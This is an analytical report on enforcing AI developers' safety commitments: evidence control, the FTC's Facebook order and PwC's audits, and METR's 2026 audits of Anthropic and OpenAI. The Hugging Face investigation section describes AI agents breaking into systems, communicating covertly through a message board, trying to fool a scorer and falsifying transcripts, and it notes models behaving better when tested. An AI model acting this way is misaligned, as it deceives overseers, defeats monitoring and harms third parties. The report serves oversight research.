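The argument from directors' duties is strongest at OpenAI. Transluce's complete report will go to a committee that can halt a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act against committee members who neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that the commitments the attorneys general obtained cover the kinds of decisions that led to the break-in, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a partial fix. A director who received a clear warning from Transluce and let OpenAI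 continue would be taking a personal risk.

Under the accord, the other signatories only have to designate a committee, and National Law Review notes that the document doesn't prescribe what the committee must do about a serious problem. So the objection that these arrangements lack a penalty is mostly right. Directors' duties make it dangerous for a board to ignore an audit completely, but the board can still respond weakly.

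Publicity may put more pressure on developers than the threat of a lawsuit. Boise State Public Radio reports that outside findings on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development alarmed many people in the field and contributed to calls for new regulation. Brundage and colleagues would add financial pressure by requiring audits for government contracts, with especially strict requirements in health and defence. If a hospital or army refused to buy an unaudited model, the developer would lose the sale even if nobody had found that it broke the law.

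### Audits compared with deferral arrangements

Audits tend to lack a sanction, while deferral arrangements tend to lack independent evidence of compliance. METR's staff at Anthropic can gather better evidence than almost any outsider has had about an AI developer, but if they find that Anthropic has broken a commitment, they can only publish that finding. The prosecutors in the Boeing case had a signed confession but relied on the company's own reports to learn whether it was complying.

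A corporate monitor combines an external audit with a conditional sanction. The monitor does much the same work as an embedded evaluator but reports to officials who can revive a criminal charge. Ericsson's guilty plea suggests that this combination makes withholding evidence riskier.

Civil authorities could build something similar from existing arrangements. California's memorandum with OpenAI does not provide for an auditor, but if Bonta's office received Transluce's complete report, it would have expert evidence to judge whether the Safety and Security Committee was doing its job. If the committee was not, the office could ask a court to intervene. A settlement of the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could go further by requiring OpenAI to give assessors the access Altman promised and setting a payment for each breach they confirm.

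Attaching penalties to audits could make employees less candid. Anthropic's employees can talk to METR as colleagues partly because nobody will fine the company for what they say. If every audit finding could lead to a penalty, lawyers would sit in on the interviews and engineers would write less down. HSBC made this argument to keep its monitor's report secret, and companies will always make it, but it has some basis. An authority can reduce the problem by reserving its heaviest penalties for developers that hide a danger or refuse to fix it, and by being more lenient with developers that let an auditor find one. Prosecutors already do something similar when they reduce fines for companies that cooperate.

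## Why enforcement weakens when the company controls the evidence

Most of the evidence about an AI developer's conduct is on its own computers or in its employees' memories. A developer that fears a penalty can influence how much of that evidence reaches an auditor or regulator, often without breaking any law. From 2012, Facebook risked a large penalty for violations and outside assessors checked its privacy controls, yet the investigation that led to its $5 billion fine began only after journalists exposed a problem.

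### Five ways to shape the record

| What the company does | Example | When it is lawful | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't create evidence | Engineers settle a safety dispute by phone and write nothing down | Almost always, unless a law, order or contract requires the test or record | Nobody thought the record would matter |
| Doesn't keep it | Chat messages delete themselves after 30 days | Until a rule requires the company to keep them or it expects an investigation | Storage costs money, and privacy rules often favour deletion |
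| Chooses what the auditor sees | The company picks the documents and the employees to interview | If the auditor's terms allow it and the company doesn't mislead anyone | The staff collecting the documents don't know about the important one |
| Limits time or tools | The auditor gets two weeks with a model and can't examine its inner workings | If no law or contract entitles the auditor to more | The release date is close, or deeper access could expose the weights to theft |
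| Edits the report | The company removes a passage before publication | If the terms allow it and the edited version doesn't mislead customers or investors | The passage would help attackers |

A company can limit the evidence without acting in bad faith, for example by redacting a report or not running a test, but the regulator is left just as short of proof. Readers can usually spot redactions because they leave visible gaps. Deciding not to run a test is the least visible of these methods, because it leaves nothing for outsiders to see, and it is also the least likely to break a law.

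Routine deletion can be hard to distinguish from obstruction. Employees of Arthur Andersen shredded documents about Enron after managers reminded them to follow the firm's document retention policy. When the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction, it observed that such policies are common and that telling employees to follow a valid one is not ordinarily wrongful. The law is stricter now, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can be a crime even before the investigation starts. But a developer that has always deleted its training logs after 90 days would probably be safe, unless a rule required it to keep them.

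Misleading an official is much riskier. Cruise committed a crime when it left the dragging out of its report to the highway safety agency.

### What withheld evidence does to the penalty

In the earlier example, a developer would gain $200 million from a breach and face a $900 million fine. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the expected loss is $270 million, so the developer complies. If the developer can withhold the decisive record in half of the cases that the regulator would otherwise have proved, p falls to 0.3 and the expected loss to $135 million. A breach then leaves the developer $65 million better off on average.

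The regulator could try to compensate with a bigger fine, which would have to exceed $1.33 billion because 0.3 × 0.5 × $1.33 billion is about $200 million. But the developer also saves more by withholding the record when the fine is bigger. Withholding it cuts the expected loss by $135 million if the fine is $900 million, and by $270 million if it is $1.8 billion.

Suppose hiding the record costs the developer $150 million, including legal fees, damaged relations with the regulator and the risk of a separate punishment for concealment. A developer already in breach then does better to hand the record over if the fine is $900 million, but to hide it if the fine is $1.8 billion.

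The bigger fine would still deter a deliberate breach, since breaching and hiding the record would cost the company $420 million in total. But many breaches aren't deliberate. An engineer might misconfigure a monitoring system, and the company might discover months later that it had broken its own framework. The fine can't prevent a breach that has already happened, and because it was doubled, the regulator is half as likely to prove what happened.

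### Why silence might give a company away

Withholding evidence helps a company only if outsiders don't assume the evidence is damaging. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, outsiders will assume the worst about a silent company, so companies will disclose what they know. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers pay more for a model if they expect a higher score. If all developers kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then publish its score to avoid looking average. Customers would know that the silent developers had scored no higher than 50, and would assume 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would publish too, lowering the assumption to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score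 of 0 had nothing to gain from publishing.

If this worked for AI developers, a regulator would hardly need the power to demand documents. It depends on several assumptions:

- The company can stay silent but can't lie. An outside check makes lying harder, though a company can still mislead people with a flattering selection of genuine results.
- Disclosure is free. If publishing a score cost a developer the equivalent of 10 points, those with scores below 20 would keep quiet. A full account of an AI developer's security would help thieves, so the cost is real.
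- Outsiders can tell good news from bad. Anthropic's biology tests showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, so publishing such results might not settle anything.
- Outsiders notice the silence and act on it. Customers may not be paying attention, and a regulator that has to prove a breach usually can't do so with silence alone.
- Everyone knows that the company has the evidence.

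The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the last assumption matters. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

Suppose only half of the developers have a safety score, and the rest never ran the test for innocent reasons. Customers know that some silent developers are hiding bad results, so they assume a silent developer's score is below 50, but they can't assume 0 because many have nothing to hide. They settle on about 41. Only developers with higher scores publish them, so a developer with a score of 5 gains 36 points by staying silent.

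If 90% of developers have a score, the score customers assume for a developer that doesn't publish one falls to about 24. If all of them have one, it falls to 0, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Honest developers that haven't been tested therefore make it easier for others to hide bad scores. The untested developers are also worse off, because customers treat them as a 41 when their expected score is 50.

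### Why a company may prefer not to know

Dye assumed that chance determines whether a manager has information, but an AI developer can often decide whether to run a test. Penalties that depend on what the developer knows give it a reason not to test, because once it finds a dangerous ability, it can no longer honestly say that it knows of none. California's SB 53, which has a good-faith exception for false statements, and the law on investor fraud both base penalties partly on what the developer knows.

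Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, fixing it would cost $200 million in delays, and the law punishes only developers that knowingly release a dangerous model. A developer that tests the model and fixes any problem would lose an average of $40 million plus the price of the test, while a developer that doesn't test would lose nothing.

A bigger fine makes testing even less attractive. If the expected loss from knowingly releasing the model were only $135 million, a developer that cared only about money would release it even after a bad test result. That result would then cost it $135 million instead of $200 million, and testing would cost $27 million on average. A fine big enough to force the delay raises that average to $40 million.

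Developers also have good reasons to test. They want to know what they are selling, and an accident could cost them far more than a delay. Penalties for negligence, such as those in the EU's AI Act, give them another reason, since a developer may be negligent if it skips a test that any careful company would run.

A direct duty to test solves only part of the problem, because the developer usually chooses the test. A developer may prefer a weak test that finds nothing over no test, because it can publish the reassuring result.

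### Facebook's 2012 order

The FTC's privacy settlement with Facebook combined a penalty held in reserve with outside assessments. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving its users. For example, users could restrict a post to their friends, but apps those friends had installed could still collect it. When a member of the public wanted a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it could seek one only if Facebook broke the settlement order. By 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) counted each misleading statement as a separate violation, so the total could be very large.

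The FTC's order against Facebook became final in August 2012 and was due to last 20 years. It banned misleading statements about privacy and required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program". An outside professional had to assess the programme after six months and then every two years, and certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. An FTC official had to approve the assessor. Facebook had to keep for five years any document that called its compliance into question, and for three years the material used for each assessment.

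As written, this order had all four things that enforcement needs: a standard, a provision for evidence, a court to find a breach, and a serious penalty.

### What PwC examined

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). When FTC staff asked what the 2015 assessment had covered, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, calling it "our client", and Facebook passed the answer on. Facebook (2015) described its privacy programme to the FTC as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

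PwC (2013), PwC (2015) and PwC (2017) all started from "Management's Assertion", a statement by Facebook's managers that the company had set up the required programme. PwC interviewed employees, observed procedures and inspected documents to examine it, but it tested controls that Facebook had written.

The lawyer Megan Gray argues in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that an assessment based on management's statements will rarely uncover something that management has overlooked. She quotes a security expert who compares the method to letting a company design its own high-jump bar and then certifying that the company cleared it. Another expert she quotes says that an assessor would check, for example, that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one.

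PwC did find one important weakness. Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data so they could build Facebook into their devices. In 2013 PwC saw only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these companies followed its privacy rules, and warned that the lack of monitoring made violations harder to detect.

According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook replaced the control that PwC had criticised with one that only required phone makers to agree to its data policy. PwC tested the new control in the following two assessments and reported no exceptions. Facebook could now pass the test without monitoring the phone makers any better.

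The public didn't learn of the warning for years. Facebook sent the FTC two versions of the first report and asked for confidentiality (Facebook, 2013). According to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*, the warning was missing from the version the FTC released in June 2018. The warning became public later that year, when Senator Ron Wyden published a letter from Facebook.

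The FTC had the warning, however, and could have objected when Facebook changed the control. In 2015 and 2017, its staff asked how far the assessments covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls.

### Cambridge Analytica

A researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, and he passed personality profiles to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After a newspaper reported this in December 2015, the researcher and the firm privately confirmed it to Facebook within days, according to the SEC (2019). Facebook decided they had broken its rules and told them to delete the data. In June 2016 the researcher told Facebook that the profiles covered about 30 million users and that he had also sold the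 firm a substantial amount of the underlying data.

PwC's third report covered February 2015 to February 2017, so Facebook learned all of this during the period under review. PwC still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) notes that the report doesn't show whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

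News reports revealed the scale of the leak in March 2018, and the FTC opened its investigation that month. Facebook later said the leak affected up to 87 million people.

Much the same thing had happened at Google, which was under a similar order. MLex reports that PwC gave Google's privacy programme a clean report in 2012, the same year the FTC sued Google for breaking the order. The FTC acted because The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's browser. In both cases journalists found problems that the orders' designers had expected the assessors to find.

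### What the assessors missed and what nobody asked them

PwC is partly responsible for the problem with the phone makers, because it had seen the weakness and then accepted an easier test. Much of what went wrong at Facebook was harder for PwC to find.

The most serious omission concerned how Facebook punished apps that misused data. Facebook did little to screen app developers before giving them access, so its privacy programme relied on punishing misuse afterwards. The Justice Department alleged that the punishment depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while only asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data.

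According to the complaint, Facebook didn't tell PwC that it took money into account when enforcing its rules. PwC might have discovered this by comparing how Facebook treated large and small advertisers that had broken the same rule. An assessor who starts from management's description of a control has little reason to make that comparison.

Other problems were outside PwC's job. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three ways the government said Facebook had broken the 2012 order: misleading users about their control over their data, misleading them about what outsiders could see, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Under the 2012 order, assessors had to examine only the programme.

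In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data about users' friends. Existing apps kept that access for another year, and more than two dozen developers kept it after that, some until June 2018. An assessor could have certified that Facebook had a procedure for approving such access without comparing the announcement with what Facebook did. Gray criticises the assessments for not identifying the company's privacy promises or analysing whether it had violated the order. Still, PwC had certified that the controls protected users' privacy, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that without knowing who was receiving the data.

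Some of the evidence never existed. Facebook had no organised system for tracking the data it gave to apps, so when it investigated in 2018 it couldn't establish where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it. The order's record-keeping rules didn't help, because Facebook couldn't keep records it had never made. The lack of a tracking system limited what investigators could prove. Facebook need not have intended this, since a fast-growing company had little commercial reason to build such an expensive system.

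### The $5 billion settlement

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), without admitting or denying the allegations. The penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, three times the maximum share of turnover that the EU's AI Act sets for fines on developers of general-purpose models.

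A fine of that size may still have been too small to deter the conduct. If Facebook had known in 2013 that a breach could cost it $5 billion but had estimated a 10% chance of paying, its expected loss would have been $500 million. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, complained that his colleagues had cited no analysis of how much Facebook gained from its violations. The FTC's 2012 penalty against Google had been more than five times Google's gains.

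Chopra also questioned whether Facebook had given the FTC all the relevant documents. He thought there were inconsistencies in its answers and found it reluctant to provide files belonging to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Chopra was a dissenter arguing against a settlement, and he thought the FTC had still found strong evidence of violations. But his account suggests that even an agency with legal power to demand documents may depend on the company to find and produce them.

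The FTC's settlement with Facebook resolved all claims that the company had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC hadn't discovered. If any missing documents showed another breach, the FTC could no longer fine Facebook for it under that order. A settlement on these terms rewards a company for withholding evidence, unless it excludes violations that the company concealed.

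### A stricter assessor

Under the new order, which took effect in April 2020, assessments must now rest on the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not mainly on management's statements (FTC, 2019). The order also prohibits Facebook from misleading the assessor. Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and risks personal penalties for false certification.

Facebook also had to find a new assessor. Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) quotes a letter in which the FTC's chairman said the agency had "effectively removed" "insufficiently rigorous" assessors by declining to approve them again. The FTC had been able to do this since 2012, but it had little reason to while the reports were reassuring.

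The replacement was the consulting firm Protiviti, whose first report came out in 2021. Protiviti said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. It found that Facebook had laid the foundations of a better programme, but identified gaps and weaknesses. MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti also thought the company was moving too slowly in several areas.

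PwC had found Facebook's controls effective three times, and the contrast with Protiviti's assessment suggests that the assessor's instructions matter. The comparison is imperfect because Protiviti examined a newer programme against a more demanding order, and any firm hired after Cambridge Analytica had reason to be tough.

Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, reports that Facebook asked the FTC to redact so much of the privacy assessment that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was fully complying. Evaluators and AI developers have since also disputed redactions.

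Facebook itself discovered at least one later failure. In 2018 it promised to stop sending users' private data to apps they hadn't used for 90 days. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, a Facebook engineer noticed in June 2020 that a coding error had let some of these apps keep receiving the data. Facebook told the FTC 13 days later. The error seems to have been an honest mistake that nobody had tested for, and the FTC learned of it because an employee looked at the code and the company chose to report what he found.

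The FTC used the incident in 2023 to argue for tightening the order again. The resulting dispute was slow. The case page, FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a decision as late as January 2025 on whether the agency had the power to modify the order. In a letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company, US senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley cite further claims by insiders that WhatsApp failed to protect users' data and may have violated the 2020 order. That order's assessments expressly cover WhatsApp, so its assessor, unlike PwC, can't treat the service as outside its responsibility.

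## What auditors of AI developers have and have not been able to see

In 2026 METR had much deeper access to AI developers than PwC had to Facebook. It read models' private reasoning, interviewed researchers and studied data on unreleased systems. It also published the terms it worked under, so its reports are the best record of what a developer will show an outsider.

An auditor who doesn't see important evidence may reach the wrong conclusion. If the auditor sees the evidence but the developer removes it from the published report, the conclusion may be right, but nobody else can check it.

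### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Early in 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several steps in the argument weak. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought they might have missed more. Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave better than usual, which makes evidence from their behaviour less reliable.

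METR (2026) added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have cited that record, and it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which a reader who saw only the survey's summary would probably not have noticed.

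METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

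Much of the evidence for Anthropic's argument, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress, was not public. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Both reviews had some effect on what the public would read, because Anthropic sent METR revised versions and METR expected the published reports to reflect the revisions.

### The terms of the four-company pilot

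Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

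The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

The pilot's weakest term let a company withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, without METR telling the public. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't know whether a fifth joined and left. A company that received a damning private report could have withdrawn and looked like one that had never taken part. Ronald Dye's model of disclosure predicts that companies with bad news will stay silent when outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with nothing to disclose.

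The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without notice.

METR said it accepted these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies. It does not take their money, but it depends on them for access. It therefore objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. Leaving out a claim it could not defend was reasonable. Avoiding comparisons was worse for the public, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company had the weakest controls.

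### The Hugging Face investigation

Soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for two days. The investigation grew to six days over three trips, and the extra time changed what the researchers found.

#### What was out of scope

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their break-in to more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

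METR had recently proposed a much broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take months and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Speed is a fair defence of the August investigation's narrow scope, but that scope meant no outsider had examined how the behaviour arose.

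#### How METR found out what was missing

The agents had used a shared store of software packages as a message board by creating folders with long names in it. OpenAI gave METR a copy of the board and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
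| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics and organised their messages, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The order of events, the agents' large joint projects and their tampering with records |

After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that gathering all of it would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to continue as long as it could describe the gaps.

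During its second visit, METR found a way to measure how complete its transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent for only three of them. OpenAI's more detailed search found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

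OpenAI invited the team back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a particular agent. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI does not seem to have hidden the missing transcripts. It confirmed the gap with its own calculation and then supplied the data while its staff were still working out what had happened. But without the message board, METR would have had no independent record to compare with the transcripts, so it might not have known how much was missing.

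#### What the fuller record changed

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. OpenAI had initially said that the models went to Hugging Face for the answers. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

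The third visit also revealed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, an agent entered a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. METR found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed the tampering.

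The tampering METR found consisted of small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, tampering matters because auditors who study AI agents depend heavily on transcripts. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out.

METR also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had described malicious code as harmless diagnostics, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

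#### The erased message board and the missing monitoring

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, so METR could not question it or test how it would behave under different conditions. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

The agents had used an earlier message board since 12 May, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which draws on OpenAI's disclosures. A team at OpenAI noticed the communication between agents that month but did not understand its significance. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

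This looks like an ordinary repair, and there is no sign that anyone tried to destroy evidence. But the lost messages might have helped show how much warning OpenAI had, which matters to California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI kept the transcripts of the agents that wrote the messages, investigators might recover some of them. METR did not look, because the earlier board was out of scope.

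OpenAI also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI therefore missed a chance to stop the attack. The reasoning was METR's main evidence, and METR could still read it weeks later because OpenAI had stored it.

#### OpenAI's edits

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model.

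METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions METR had marked. But METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its findings. Readers can't compare the drafts, so they can't judge whether the changes in tone made OpenAI look better than it deserved.

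### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR had its most extensive access at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's AI development. It studied training data, computing use, the test scores of unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and interviewed employees.

METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

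Access to unreleased models mattered for judging the rate of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores made that argument untenable.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also provided a table of important evidence, marking which items it could discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

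The missing evidence was also open to interpretation. METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it into one picture, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Another expert could have reached a different estimate from the same data. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

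For example, METR reported no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. The public could still read that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

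METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", meaning how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This bears on one of Anthropic's commitments, because its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. From reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. To test that view, an outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

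Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

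McCandlish also described the assessment as separate from Anthropic's new programme of embedded evaluators. METR's new terms allow Anthropic to make only narrow redactions, whereas in November it used a broad right to redact. METR's next report will show whether Anthropic interprets those limits strictly when the findings are uncomfortable.

### The negotiations over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of its sources said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

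Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

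These replies still leave companies room for a good deal of control over evaluators. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they can cover most of a report when almost everything an evaluator learns is confidential. Anthropic's right to approve the work of new evaluators also leaves room for control, and new evaluators have the least power to object.

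More than 200 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control over findings. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced gave their main evaluators more freedom than Reuters' sources had described in early October. Public pressure may have changed the companies' minds, or the sources may have seen only an opening position.

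### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done wrong. He says that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

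Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in their letter to OpenAI that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

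OpenAI rejected this account in a statement quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It did not publicly explain what the three had done, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

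The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who passes secrets to outsiders without permission, and it can have good reasons not to publish the details. But Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI complained about their contact with outside organisations, and the company has not named a different offence.

The dismissals can make other employees more guarded with auditors even if OpenAI's account is right. An engineer who believes that account still doesn't know what the researchers did, and so can't tell how much it is safe to say to an auditor. The easiest way to avoid trouble is to answer only the question asked. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected the dismissals to discourage speech whatever had happened.

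METR spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers during its August investigation and described them as forthcoming. They helped it understand what the data contained and what was missing. A later auditor with the same formal access could learn much less if employees were afraid to mention records it had not asked about, and the loss could leave almost no trace. So far there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

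The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It didn't, and METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November.

### The developers' case for limits

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public and, in fewer cases, from auditors. One is to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who has seen how a company trains its best model could unintentionally pass that knowledge to a competitor. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time.

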